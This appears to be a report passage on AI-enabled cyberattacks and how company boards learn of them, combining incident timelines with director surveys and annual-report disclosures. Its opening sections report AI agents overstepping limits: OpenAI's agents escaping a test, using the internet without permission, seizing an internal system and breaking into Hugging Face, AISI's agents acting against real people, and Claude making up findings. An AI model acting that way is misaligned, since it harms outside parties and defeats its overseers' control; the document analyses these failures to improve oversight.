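The first widely discussed case of AI agents carrying out most of an attack is the campaign that Anthropic disclosed on 13 November 2025. The attackers used Claude against about thirty organisations and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work. The company had noticed the campaign in mid-September, so the threat existed about two months before the announcement.

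The percentage is Anthropic's estimate of what its own product did, and outside security researchers complained that the company had published no technical evidence they could check. Anthropic also said that Claude often exaggerated its findings or made them up, which forced the attackers to verify its work. The campaign shows that agents could do much of the work in a real operation in 2025, but it doesn't establish how much faster or more successful they made it.

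By late 2026 governments were reporting such attacks on themselves. WXXI News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack* (2026) describes three:

- The European Commission detected an AI-assisted attack on 22 October and temporarily shut down several applications. It had restored most of them by 19 November.
- In Britain, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said on 30 November that AI tools had enabled an attack on the welfare and pensions department, which had forced some services offline the week before.
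- Canada's foreign ministry discovered a breach of its system for export permits on 25 November.

In these cases, unlike in a test, members of the public could not use services they needed. AI's contribution is less certain. Canada did not name its attackers or say whether they had taken any information, and its statement did not connect the breach to the European or British attacks. Canadian officials said that many of the techniques were already well known, and that AI helped attackers find and use weaknesses more quickly. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) similarly judges that AI is unlikely to change what hostile groups want, but is highly likely to make them faster and more efficient and let them operate on a larger scale.

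The attack on the Commission also suggests that frontier tests are an imperfect guide to everyday risk. According to Help Net Security's *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* (2026), the EU's own security team reportedly found that the attackers had used an open-source tool that runs attacks largely by itself. Withholding a developer's most capable model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, doesn't take such tools out of circulation. A board that watches only the newest models may overlook what older or freely available ones already let attackers do.

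### How OpenAI learned what its agents had done

The intruders at Hugging Face turned out to be OpenAI's agents. Nobody had told them to attack the company. They were taking a test of hacking ability and went looking for material that would help them pass. OpenAI's August technical report gives enough dates to reconstruct who knew what, and when.

The first signs came around 26 May, when an internal team saw an agent using the internet, which it should not have been able to do, and agents leaving messages for one another. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June. On-call staff traced the activity to a cyber test and advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents' activity caused an internal system to fail. The next day, investigators found that agents had gained full control of that system. OpenAI took it offline, fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed its cyber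 tests on 7 July.

Agents were back on the internet on 8 July, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems. They reached internal data and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face detected the intrusion that week, reported it to law enforcement and told the public on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible.

*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the events from a talk by OpenAI staff. On 16 July, the day of that announcement, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to ask whether the attack had affected it. Three days later, OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems. On 20 July it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen login details and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because the attackers had used them. OpenAI realised only then that it had found the attacker.

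OpenAI made its role in the breach public on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. That was ten days after the break-in began and eight weeks after OpenAI staff first saw an agent online without permission. By Willison's account, the agents went from a first foothold to control of several groups of Hugging Face's servers in under 13 hours.

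OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Their importance is easier to see in hindsight, and not all of them concerned the same agents. OpenAI says it has no evidence connecting some of the May activity to the July breach. The response to the 27 June alarm is harder to excuse, because two weeks before the break-in, the staff who investigated the alarm had correctly identified the test causing the trouble.

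This case only partly supports the prediction, drawn from Collingridge's dilemma, that a developer's staff will be the first to know of a danger. Some of OpenAI's staff saw the warning signs before anyone outside the company, but the company as a whole did not connect them with an attack on a third party until that party announced it. For an outsider who needs a warning, it makes little difference whether the developer lacks the information or fails to recognise it.

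### Dates for the other incidents

The table lists the Hugging Face case alongside others from 2026. In the first four rows, models or agents went beyond what their developers intended. In the last two, outside attackers used AI against public bodies. A dash marks a missing date.

| Case | Event | Detection | Notice to those affected | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face by 16 July; OpenAI on 19 July | 20 July | Hugging Face on 16 July; OpenAI on 21 July |
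| Anthropic's models and three organisations | From April | – | – | 30 July |
| Google's test of its Gemini model | May | – | – | September |
| OpenAI and Australia's Medicare portal | June | – | – | September |
| European Commission | – | 22 October | – | 19 November |
| Canada's export permit system | – | 25 November | From 30 November | 30 November |

Anthropic took three to four months from the earliest event to publication. The interval was three to five months for Google and two to four for the Medicare case, depending on the exact days. If capability was doubling every four months, it grew by a factor of about 1.4 to 2.4 in those intervals. Another company with the same weakness in its own tests would have had no public warning in the meantime.

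Hugging Face published within days of detecting the intrusion. Canada took five days and the Commission four weeks. These bodies had been attacked and had services to restore, so they were unlikely to overlook the incident. A developer whose agent strays into someone else's system may see no disruption to its own. This explains some of the developers' slowness and suggests that they need to search for such events deliberately.

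The incidents in the table are not a representative sample. Intrusions that nobody has noticed are missing, so typical delays may well be longer than these. The table can also make careful developers look slow, because they search their old records and publish old incidents that other developers never look for. A long interval may therefore mean either that a company withheld an incident it knew about or that it found the incident late. Distinguishing the two requires the date of detection, which is one of the dates most often missing.

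Government testers have had the same trouble as the companies. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes an incident the institute had reported in August, in which agents on one of its cyber tests went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. AISI paused its most dangerous tests. It resumed most of its work around 1 October, after tightening internet access and starting to monitor tests as they ran.

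OpenAI warned the public about Astra's abilities before AISI could publish its test, but developers took from ten days to several months to tell the public when their own agents did the damage. The best documented case contradicts the claim that industry is the fastest to learn of incidents.

### What the developers' boards knew

Published sources contain little information about when directors learned of any of this. Anthropic's announcement of 7 April shows that its management knew by then what Mythos Preview could do, but not whether the board heard weeks earlier or on the same day.

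OpenAI's report is more detailed, but its account of the alarms before the breach does not mention the directors. It describes what the on-call staff decided and what the incident investigators found. It adds that the significance of the agents' messages to one another was "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response at that time." The report's plan of action covers containment, monitoring, model training and incident handling, and none of its section headings concerns the board.

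Even less detail was public in the first weeks. In *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, Forlini (2026) reported on 29 July that Hugging Face, which had suffered the attack, had explained it at length, while OpenAI, whose agents had carried it out, had published only seven bullet points.

If the leaders in charge of incidents did not understand what the agents were doing, they could not have explained it to the directors. The information had stopped several levels below the board. A standing instruction to report every escape from a test environment to a board committee might have helped. With that rule, directors could have known by 5 July that agents had taken over an internal system, two days before OpenAI resumed its cyber tests and six days before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

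## What directors and security chiefs say in surveys

Companies rarely publish what their directors knew or when they learned it, so most evidence about boards in general comes from surveys. Some are surveys of directors, and others are of security chiefs and other executives, who see what the board receives and what it does next. Directors tend to describe their boards as well organised but short of expertise, and the executives who report to them are less complimentary.

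Most of these surveys measure awareness or an early decision, such as putting AI on an agenda or adopting a framework. They rarely measure whether a company has rehearsed an attack and recovered in time. They also don't cover regulators, so they can show roughly when boards acted but not whether regulators acted first.

### What boards have on their agendas

Each quarter the US National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD) asks directors, "What are the top business issues on your board's agenda in the upcoming quarter?" They can choose up to five. *NACD Quarterly Survey* (Sikora, 2026) reports answers from 132 directors of public companies, collected from 16 to 30 June 2026. AI was chosen by 65% of them, up from 27% in the first quarter of 2025. A record 43% chose cyber threats, which ranked behind only AI and shifting economic conditions. Among directors of private companies, 74% chose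 AI and 39% chose cyber threats.

Sikora thinks Claude Mythos Preview drove much of the concern about cyber threats. One director listed "Mythos and AI-driven threats, new attacks on AI systems", and another's company had already received deepfake voicemails. The survey opened ten weeks after Anthropic announced the model and closed two weeks later. So up to 43% of these boards had made time to discuss the threat within about one cycle of quarterly meetings, though probably fewer did so because of Mythos, since some would have discussed cyber threats anyway.

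Mythos explains less of the rise in AI as a topic. AI had already tied with economic conditions for first place in the last quarter of 2025, months before the announcement, and boards had other questions about it to discuss, such as what to buy and which jobs it might change. NACD lists AI and cyber threats as separate issues, and its published percentages don't show exactly how many directors chose both. Of the 132 respondents, about 86 chose AI and 57 chose cyber threats, so at least 11 and at most 57 chose both.

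An earlier survey makes the rise in concern about cyber threats look even steeper. Corporate Board Member's *What Directors Think 2026* (2026) gives the answers of more than 200 directors of US public companies in autumn 2025. Only 10% chose cybersecurity and data privacy, and 8% chose business continuity and crisis planning. AI and other digital matters got 44%, according to Morrison (2026), in *Directors Speak!*

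Boards' attention to cyber threats probably rose, but the increase from 10% to 43% doesn't show by how much, because the two surveys asked different questions. The autumn survey asked which three topics directors would give priority at their next meeting, while NACD asked for up to five issues already on the agenda for a whole quarter. If respondents use every choice, moving from three choices to five could by itself lift a topic from 10% to about 17%. Directors may also put something on the agenda that they would not personally have prioritized.

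Australian directors seem to rank cyber risk lower than they did a few years ago. Mark Rigotti, who heads the Australian Institute of Company Directors, cited the institute's Director Sentiment Index and said that cyber had been among directors' top five concerns four years earlier. For the past 18 months, he said, it had been outside the top five, behind issues such as geopolitical risk and productivity (Garaca Djurdjevic, 2026, *How AI is forcing boards to rethink cyber readiness*).

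Rigotti worried that directors were preparing for the familiar kind of attack, though he did not think they were ignoring cyber risk. A ranking of directors' concerns can't show whether he was right, because cyber risk can drop in the ranking when other concerns grow, even if directors worry about it as much as before.

Business leaders in other surveys rank cyber risk higher. In KPMG's 2026 survey of chief executives, described in People Matters' *AI, cybersecurity and talent gaps dominate CEOs' business priorities in 2026*, 31% called cybersecurity and data security the leading threat to growth, the most common answer. BDO's *Cyber risk surges to the top of the business agenda* reports a similar finding from 500 respondents. The questions and respondents differed from those in the Australian index, so these results don't contradict it.

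### How much 65% of 132 people can tell us

If NACD had picked its 132 respondents at random from all directors of US public companies, chance alone could have made the result too high or too low. The usual estimate of that sampling error, for a share *p* of *n* people, is

1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

For the 65% who chose AI, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Multiply 0.65 by 0.35, which gives 0.2275.
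2. Divide by 132, which gives about 0.0017.
3. Take the square root, about 0.0415.
4. Multiply by 1.96, which gives 0.081, or about 8 percentage points.

The range therefore runs from 57% to 73%. Ranges calculated this way would include the true share in about 95 of every 100 random samples.

Chance can't plausibly explain the 38-point rise from 27%, since the margin of error on the difference is 11 points if the survey of early 2025 was about the same size. Cyber threats ranked third, above geopolitical volatility, which 38% of respondents chose, but the gap was about seven people and could easily be due to chance.

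The larger problem, which the calculation does not cover, is that the respondents chose to answer. Directors whose boards have recently discussed AI may be keener to fill in a survey about board agendas than directors whose boards have not. If directors with AI on their agendas were twice as likely to reply, a true share of 48% would produce the 65% that NACD found. Ten times as many replies would cut the sampling error to under 3 points but would not reduce this bias.

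Self-selection distorts the increase in NACD's figure less than its level. If the same sort of person answers every quarter, the bias is similar each time and mostly cancels out when we compare quarters.

### What directors say about their own oversight

In June 2026, the accounting and advisory firm BDO surveyed more than 200 directors of US companies, and 80% said their board had "a clear governance framework" for overseeing AI adoption and cybersecurity risk (Geller, 2026, *Boards confident on cybersecurity, AI oversight, but tech changes outpace readiness*).

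That question covers both cybersecurity and AI, so a director whose board has overseen cybersecurity for ten years but never adopted an AI policy has no accurate way to answer it. Boards were also confident in an earlier BDO survey, in which only 17% admitted to lacking a robust vision for adopting technology and reducing cyber risk. Nearly half the directors in the 2026 survey thought board members needed cybersecurity expertise, so directors can be confident in a framework and still doubt the people using it.

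Fewer boards discuss AI at every meeting. Protiviti's *Only 26% of Directors Discuss AI at Every Board Meeting* (2026) reports a survey that the consultancy ran in the last quarter of 2025 with BoardProspects, an online community and recruitment marketplace for directors. Despite the title, the 772 respondents included senior executives as well as board members. The 17% in the Harvard forum's 2025 survey came from a different group, so the two figures don't show a trend.

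Protiviti also found that AI is on the agenda of every board meeting at 63% of the organisations that report a high return on their AI spending, and at 13% of those that report a low one. Similarly, in an October release from EY (2025), companies with oversight committees and real-time monitoring of AI reported gains in revenue. Neither comparison shows that the oversight caused the returns. A company whose AI projects are going well has more to tell its board, and a respondent who is pleased with AI may give generous answers about both oversight and returns.

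PwC's survey has the most detail on skills. In July 2026, PwC's *Board oversight of AI transformation* (2026) reported that 71% of directors considered AI "the board capability most in need of strengthening". The full results, published in September as PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026), show that the question asked directors to choose up to three skills that the board as a whole needed to strengthen. The 71% could therefore include directors who were more worried about another skill, such as finance. The result shows that most directors think their boards need better AI skills, which is a weaker claim than the one PwC made in July.

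About 600 directors of US public companies took part in the survey. Other results suggest that boards are slow to fill the skill gaps they report. When considering a new director, 81% rated fit with the board's culture as very important, and 27% said the same of specialised expertise such as AI or cybersecurity. More than half wanted at least one colleague replaced, yet only 36% of those directors said their boards considered skill gaps in succession planning. Directors' published biographies are better evidence of what they know than their ratings of themselves.

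The survey also found that some boards had acted. According to OKdiario's *El 71% de los consejeros cree que necesita más formación en IA*, 58% of directors said that in the previous twelve months their boards had met the security chief more often, 44% that they had clarified how managers should escalate serious cyber incidents, and 42% that they had given directors more training. That period began well before the Mythos announcement, so we can't tell how many of these decisions were a response to it.

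### What people who report to boards say

PwC and The Conference Board, a business research group, also ask executives to rate their boards. PwC's *Board effectiveness* (2026) reports the answers of 523 executives surveyed in 2025. Only 41% rated their board's overall effectiveness as excellent or good, up from 35% the year before. Their board was slow to react to emerging risks and opportunities, according to 35%, and 34% said it was not keeping pace with digital transformation. Among financial services executives, 50% said their board was not keeping pace.

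Executives who had more contact with the board rated it more favourably. Of those who were also board members, 95% gave a favourable rating. The share fell to 71% among those who attended every meeting, 45% among those who attended most, 26% among those who attended some, and 17% among those who rarely dealt with the board. PwC suggests that closer contact gives executives a more nuanced understanding of the board's difficulties. But executives who belong to the board are also rating themselves, and those who rarely meet it may be relying on hearsay. The most useful ratings probably come from non-members who attend all or most meetings, though the ratings of these two groups also differ widely.

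Executives accept some of the blame. About a third said that management could help by being more open about key risks and internal problems.

IANS, a security research firm, reports in *Boards Give CISO Cybersecurity Reporting a Mixed Grade* (2026) that only 29% of directors called their security chief's updates very effective. It conducted the study with Artico Search and The CAP Group. Reports on how evolving threats affected the company did worst, with 53% of directors saying the quality needed improvement. Another 47% said the same of reports on trends in AI and other new technology. Reports on regulatory trends did far better, with 82% rating them satisfactory or excellent.

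These percentages are based on answers from only 17 directors, collected in December 2025, according to IANS's *New Report Reveals Key Gaps in Board-CISO Strategic Dialogue on Cyber Risks*. So 53% is nine people, 47% is eight, and 29% is five. Even if IANS had chosen the directors at random, the true share behind the 53% could be anywhere from about 30% to 75%. The study also used answers from 663 security chiefs, but those came from a different survey and don't make the directors' ratings more precise.

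PwC's larger survey also found directors dissatisfied with the information they receive. OKdiario reports that only 46% rated the information on their company's AI strategy as good or excellent, and 82% said that information on measures linking AI's results and risks to business performance was fair, poor or missing. The questions were about AI in the business, not AI-assisted attacks, but the answers suggest that dissatisfaction extends beyond the nine directors who expressed it in the IANS study.

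IANS reports that security chiefs get roughly 30 minutes with directors, and that at 35% of boards only a committee hears their updates. Half an hour is enough to review the budget and last quarter's incidents, but it leaves little time to discuss how an attacker might use a model released the previous week.

### Attacks carried out with AI

Most of the survey questions so far have been about AI in general, and a board that discusses AI at every meeting may be talking only about customer chatbots. Surveys need questions about attacks to show whether companies are ready for agentic cyber threats. Few include them, and the respondents to those that do are mostly security staff and executives.

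EY (2026) surveyed 500 senior security leaders at large US companies between 19 December 2025 and 8 January 2026. All were at director level or above, which here means a management grade, not a board seat. Almost all (96%) considered AI-enabled attacks a significant threat to their organisation, and fewer than half were strongly confident that it could defend itself against a major AI-enabled breach. Security leaders were therefore already worried three months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

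About half of them (48%) also estimated that AI had enabled at least a quarter of their organisation's cyber incidents in the past year. That estimate deserves less weight than the others because victims often can't tell whether a well-written fraudulent email came from a model or a competent human.

Between May and July 2026, after the announcement, PwC surveyed a wider group of 3,934 business and technology leaders in 71 countries (Help Net Security, *Botnets, adversarial attacks and data poisoning top leaders’ AI threat list*, 2026). Half of the security and technology executives put attacks on AI systems among their top five gaps in preparedness, ahead of every other threat. These attacks include poisoning the data a model learns from and subtly altering its input so that it gives a wrong answer.

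News reports disagree about this result. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Threats Top Cybersecurity Preparedness Gap, PwC Finds* says that 52% considered adversarial AI attacks the biggest gap. But Asharq Al-Awsat's *الذكاء الاصطناعي يرفع مخاطر الأمن السيبراني... والشركات تختلف على من يتحمل المسؤولية* says that 52% named adversarial attacks as a worrying risk, and that about half of security leaders felt least prepared for attacks on AI systems. The magazine seems to have merged the two questions, and respondents who put a risk in their top five don't necessarily consider it the biggest.

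In PwC's survey, 84% of security and finance leaders expected their cyber budgets to grow, but only 39% had fully formalised plans for keeping critical operations running, or restoring them, after a cyber incident. Nearly a quarter were not developing formal plans at all. The question about plans comes closer than anything else in these surveys to measuring tested readiness, but it does not measure it, because a company can have a complete plan that it has never rehearsed. Only 47% said that cybersecurity was a standing item on the board's agenda.

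The law firm MinterEllison surveyed 150 senior decision-makers at Australian companies. Garaca Djurdjevic reports that AI-enabled threats rivalled ransomware as their main concern for the first time in the survey series. While 95% said they had a formal framework for governing AI, 71% had suffered at least one cyber incident in the past year. A company with such a framework can still have incidents because rules on how staff use AI don't stop criminals from logging in with stolen passwords.

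### A company's own agents

Surveys provide even less information about agents that exceed their authority inside the company that runs them. In July 2026, OpenAI's board faced the questions of what the company's own agents were doing and whether anyone would notice. None of the director survey figures above covers those questions.

An EY study from September 2026 found that companies' plans for AI did not reflect the agents they were already using (Geller, 2026, *Companies’ AI strategies don’t account for their agentic tools*). Many respondents were not sure they could detect an unauthorised agent in their organisation. Nearly three-quarters of the firms required a human to be involved in important decisions, but a firm can't enforce that rule on an agent it doesn't know about.

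Even this study doesn't fully cover the second form of agentic threat. An unauthorised agent may be one that an employee installed without asking, whereas the agents that broke into Hugging Face were part of an approved test and then went beyond it. A company could have a complete list of its agents and still not know what one of them was doing.

Many companies also differ on who would have to warn of a problem. In PwC's survey across 71 countries, 29% of respondents said the technology function was accountable for AI risk, 26% said a dedicated AI leader or team, and 17% said the security function. Asharq Al-Awsat reports that 11% of the respondents found responsibility unclear because several functions shared it.

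Only 22% of security leaders would let AI agents take defensive action without human approval. Many boards, however, want their companies to move faster. Gartner (2025), a research and advisory firm, says that 71% of boards want their companies to take more technology risk and are pressing executives to show that they are moving quickly enough on AI. Under that pressure, managers have less reason to volunteer that they have lost track of some agents.

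### Surveys whose sponsors sell the remedy

Nearly every organisation that surveys boards also sells something to them. The table lists the main surveys, who answered them and what each sponsor offers.

| Sponsor | Respondents | Main subject | What the sponsor sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| NACD | 132 directors of public companies | Board agendas | Membership and training for directors |
| BDO | Over 200 directors | Oversight of AI and cyber risk | Audit and advice |
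| Protiviti and BoardProspects | 772 directors and executives | AI in general | Consulting; recruitment of directors |
| PwC | About 600 directors | Board skills and oversight | Audit and advice, including for boards |
| EY | 500 security leaders | Attacks carried out with AI | Security consulting |
| IANS, Artico Search and The CAP Group | 17 directors | Security chiefs' reports | Advice and recruitment |
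| MinterEllison | 150 decision-makers | Cyber risk and AI | Legal advice |

A sponsor's commercial interest shows most clearly in its headlines. Diligent, which sells governance software with AI features, ran the autumn 2025 survey with Corporate Board Member. Diligent's *Boards Double Down on Scenario Planning, but 90% Lack AI Tools* takes its title from a finding that 10% of directors were using AI tools to manage growing complexity. The other 90% may have had such tools but not used them, or seen no need for them.

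OnBoard (2026), which sells board-meeting software, surveyed 531 governance professionals and found that 92% of directors had used AI for board work in the past six months. Of those, 60% sat on boards with no formal AI policy. OnBoard recommends a written policy and a secure system of the kind it sells. By contrast, PwC found that 40% of directors used AI in their oversight role. Different definitions could explain much of this gap. A director who once asked a chatbot to summarise a long paper has used AI for board work, but may not think of that as part of overseeing the company. People who answer a software company's survey may also be more interested in software than most directors are.

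A sponsor's commercial interest is a reason to check its figures, but not enough reason to discard them. NACD and PwC publish their questions and the number of respondents, so readers can see what the percentages mean. EY gives its dates, its sample and a margin of error of 4 points. Some results also go against the sponsor's interest. BDO could sell advice more easily if most directors said their oversight was unclear, but 80% said it was clear. That figure is more likely to reflect directors' generosity towards their own work than commercial bias.

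### Why confidence and competence diverge

Surveys of confidence often ask whether an organisation has something in place, but competence depends on whether it works. In EY's study of security leaders, 97% had a framework for governing AI in cybersecurity, but only 20% said that their organisation had optimised it and made it part of its culture. A director who had read and approved such a framework could truthfully call it clear, even if the security leader reported that the organisation had not yet optimised it.

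Internal auditors, who check whether controls work, are less confident than directors. In a 2025 survey by the software company AuditBoard (Corporate Compliance Insights, 2025), 28% of 213 internal audit leaders were confident that their teams could audit AI risks effectively. They also reported that 63% of organisations had not yet defined a formal risk appetite or governance framework for AI. BDO's directors were much more positive, though they answered later and only about the United States. Insurance Business' *Widening ‘AI proof gap’ exposes weak governance behind board-level enthusiasm* reports that 78% of nearly 1,000 US business leaders lacked full confidence that they could pass an independent audit of AI governance within 90 days. The 78% would include leaders who were fairly sure of passing.

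People are also poor judges of their own knowledge, so it helps to test them. In July and August 2025, EY surveyed 975 senior executives anonymously online, using a method described in Outsourcing Today's *EY*. The survey described five AI-related risks and asked for the right controls for each. IT Brief Asia reports that only 12% of respondents worldwide got all five right.

If executives answered each of the five questions correctly 65% of the time, and one answer had no bearing on the next, about 12% would get all five right. The result could therefore come from executives who know most of the material and make a mistake or two. But a company needs the right control for whichever risk it meets, and at that rate executives would have a worrying one-in-three chance of choosing the wrong one. EY tested executives, so directors could have done better or worse.

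An earlier round of EY's research, reported in June 2025, found that nearly three-quarters of companies had built AI into initiatives across the organisation, but only a third had responsible controls for the models they were using (EY, 2025). Euronews (2025) quotes the research's finding that many leaders of companies that had fully integrated AI had "misplaced confidence" in their practices.

Leaders may be more optimistic about what they run than about other things. In KPMG's survey, 84% of chief executives were confident in their own company's growth over three years, up from 79% a year earlier, while 65% were confident in the global economy, down from 68%. Any one chief executive's answer could be reasonable, because many companies can do well in a poor economy. But when leaders as a group become more confident in their own companies and less confident in the global economy, their high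 ratings of their own defences are weak evidence that those defences are good.

Boards get little feedback that would correct their mistakes. Quarterly figures reveal a bad sales plan, but a bad plan for recovering from a cyberattack goes unnoticed until there is an attack or a rehearsal. A year without a serious incident feels like success, although the company may only have been lucky. Rigotti, who took part in three simulated attacks within a year, found that too many people in the room slowed decisions and that unclear delegations left managers waiting. A written framework is unlikely to reveal either problem.

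Security chiefs also have biases. In EY's survey, 85% of the security leaders who were using AI said their budget was too small to meet AI-enabled threats. They may well be right, but they would also benefit from a bigger budget, and a frightened board is more likely to approve one. Neither their low confidence nor the directors' high confidence is a direct measure of the company's defences.

None of these surveys compares a director with the security chief of the same company. BDO's 80% and EY's "less than half" come from surveys of different companies, taken six months apart with different questions, so they can't show that any particular board is overconfident. A better survey would ask both people the same factual question, such as how long it took to restore the most important system in the last rehearsal. The invented insurer Calder Mutual would have looked ready if judged by its approved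 budget, but not if judged by its first rehearsal.

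## What company filings and board biographies show

Companies have to be more careful in their annual reports than people answering a survey, because US law punishes false statements in those reports. Companies listed in the United States file the reports on Form 10-K with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market. Before the annual meeting, they also send shareholders a proxy statement, which describes the directors and their committees. Researchers have searched both documents for mentions of AI. Most of what they found is evidence of awareness, and some, such as a committee's new responsibility for AI, is evidence of an early decision.

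### Why a company lists a risk

A risk factor is a risk that a company describes as significant in its 10-K. The federal standard, quoted in Ragan's *More companies see new risks to reputation from AI*, requires companies to disclose only risks "to which reasonable investors would attach importance". If a company omits one of these, the SEC may take action and shareholders may sue.

These penalties give lawyers a reason to list AI as a risk even if they doubt it will hurt the business. A paragraph on AI is easy to add, and if they leave it out and the share price falls after an AI failure, shareholders can claim the company hid the danger. US law also protects many corporate forecasts from lawsuits when meaningful warnings accompany them. A company can include these warnings without its directors having discussed AI. National Law Review's *What Corporate America Fears About AI* (2025) calls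 the drafting of risk factors "inherently defensive", though it argues that the risks companies choose to highlight are revealing.

A majority of a company's directors must sign its 10-K, so they at least have the chance to read it. But the risk section averages 13 pages at Fortune 500 companies, and a signature doesn't show that a director noticed the sentence about AI.

### Thirty thousand annual reports

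In the largest study, *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025) at Maastricht University searched more than 30,000 10-Ks from over 7,000 companies, covering the reporting years 2020 to 2024. Their software split each report into its standard sections and looked for words such as "artificial intelligence", "machine learning", "chatbot" and "deepfake". It found over 110,000 matches in about 50,700 different sentences.

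To check the method, the researchers read 385 matches chosen at random. Two had nothing to do with AI, and from this they estimated that at least 98.78% of all matches were genuine. They did not measure how many mentions the software missed, so their totals are probably slightly low.

| Reporting year | Companies mentioning AI anywhere in the 10-K | Average number of sentences about AI in those reports |
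|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 13% | 5.0 |
| 2021 | 17% | 6.0 |
| 2022 | 19% | 6.3 |
| 2023 | 35% | 7.5 |
| 2024 | 51% | 9.3 |

Mentions in the risk section grew faster, from 4% of companies in 2020 to 43% in 2024. Nearly all of that growth came after 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Over the same five years, mentions in the section where companies describe their business only doubled, from 12% to nearly 25%.

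In the 2024 reports, 26% of companies mentioned AI as a risk but not as part of their business, while 7% did the reverse. Many companies may see AI as something that competitors or criminals will use against them. Another explanation, which Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues also raise, is legal risk. The SEC has punished companies for exaggerating their use of AI, so a cautious lawyer will remove boasts about AI but keep warnings about it.

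The accuracy check shows that the sentences are about AI, but not that anyone at the company takes the risk seriously. A single phrase is enough for a company to count towards the 43%. For example, the energy technology company Baker Hughes mentioned AI in passing when it warned that hackers were improving their "techniques and tools (including artificial intelligence)".

### What fifty of the companies wrote

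To find out what the warnings contained, the Maastricht researchers read the 2024 reports of 50 companies that had mentioned AI in their risk sections. Ten were the largest US technology companies, and 20 were chosen at random. The other 20 were chosen at random from companies that had named AI as a risk for the first time and did not mention it when describing their business. After removing headings and vague remarks, the researchers were left with 444 sentences.

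Two annotators independently labelled every sentence as a legal, competitive, reputational or societal risk, or a combination of these. Societal risks included cyberattacks, fraud, discrimination and technical failure. The annotators agreed on the societal label 93% of the time. Adjusted for chance agreement, their score was 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed least on competitive risks, with a score of 0.60.

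Companies wrote most about legal risks, such as new regulation and copyright. The average report had 11 sentences on legal risks, 8 on competition, 5 on societal risks and 2 on reputation.

Of the 50 companies, 27 mentioned AI in connection with cyberattacks or other mass harm. In the general random group, 11 of 20 did. If the same share held across the 43% of listed companies that named AI as a risk, then about 24% of all listed companies (43% × 55%) warned of AI-assisted attacks in their 2024 reports. Because this estimate rests on only 20 companies, the true figure could be between about 15% and 32%.

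Those warnings concern attackers who use AI. The study found no disclosures about dangerous AI capabilities or about several AI systems interacting harmfully. Nor did any company warn directly of the other form of agentic threat, in which a company's own agent exceeds its authority. The closest disclosure was a general warning by 19 companies that AI might be unreliable, which describes a chatbot's mistakes better than an agent breaking into a system. The omission is not surprising, because these reports covered 2024, before the best-known incidents.

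Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found generic wording in all three groups but did not measure how common it was. The large technology companies also tended to attribute societal risks to other people. Meta, which develops AI models itself, warned that "we may not have insight into, or control over, the practices of third parties". Some companies were more specific. Cognizant, an IT services firm, wrote that testing new AI for security, accuracy and bias could cost enough to reduce its profits.

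None of this covers OpenAI or Anthropic. Both were private companies in those years and did not file 10-Ks.

### The largest companies, in America and Europe

The Conference Board has tracked the AI risk factors disclosed by companies in the S&P 500, an index of 500 of the largest US listed companies. Its figures come from *7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures* (2025) and *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (2026). Vien (2025) gives the 58% for 2024 and notes that the Conference Board defines AI broadly. A dash means that these sources don't give the figure.

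| Filings | Companies disclosing an AI risk | Companies disclosing an AI-related cyber risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 12% | – |
| 2024 | 58% | 20% |
| 2025, to 15 August | 72% | 20% |
| 2025, as of December | 83% | – |

The last two rows cover the same year, so the rise from 72% to 83% is not year-on-year growth. If the 72% was a share of all 500 companies, late filers could explain the rise, because it would take only 55 more disclosures. If it was a share of the companies that had already filed, at least 39% of the index would have had to file after mid-August, even if all of those late filers mentioned AI. That is implausible because most large US companies file by early March. Neither release explains the difference, and the Conference Board may have changed how it counts.

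The share also depends on how strict the count is. Niemann, who leads research on boards at the accounting firm EY, looked at the Fortune 100, the largest US companies by revenue, and counted only those that listed AI as a separate risk factor, not those that just mentioned it under another heading. In 2025, 36% of the companies met this standard, up from 14% the year before.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. About three months later, when most large companies filed their next annual reports, few listed AI as a risk. A year after that, most of the S&P 500 did. The typical company in the index therefore took roughly three to 15 months to acknowledge AI risk in public. Smaller companies were slower. In the Maastricht study, more than half had still not done so when the data was collected on 1 April 2025, 28 months after ChatGPT's release.

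The share of companies that acknowledged AI-related cyber risk stayed at 20%, while more companies disclosed AI risks of some kind. Among companies that disclosed any AI risk, the share citing cyber risk therefore fell from 34% to 28%. Only 40 companies, or 8% of the index, said AI makes cyberattacks larger, more sophisticated or less predictable. Another 18 cited weaknesses at suppliers. The most common concern was reputation, which 38% mentioned.

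Executives rank these risks differently. In a survey in the April 2026 release, 58% named cybersecurity and data breaches as the most significant AI-related risk to their company. The 130 respondents worked in governance, sustainability and corporate citizenship (Morrison, 2026, *AI Governance*), so probably few were security specialists. Nearly all large companies already list hacking as a risk factor, and their lawyers may see no need to add that hackers now use AI. The 20% therefore probably understates how many companies know about the threat.

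European companies more readily describe AI as a cyber danger. The Conference Board's *AI and the New Cyber Risk Landscape* (2026) examined the annual reports of companies in the S&P Europe 350 from 2023 to 2025. The companies most often said that AI makes attacks faster, larger and more sophisticated, through automated phishing, malware and deepfakes that defeat identity checks. Some warned that an attack could stop production or logistics as well as digital services.

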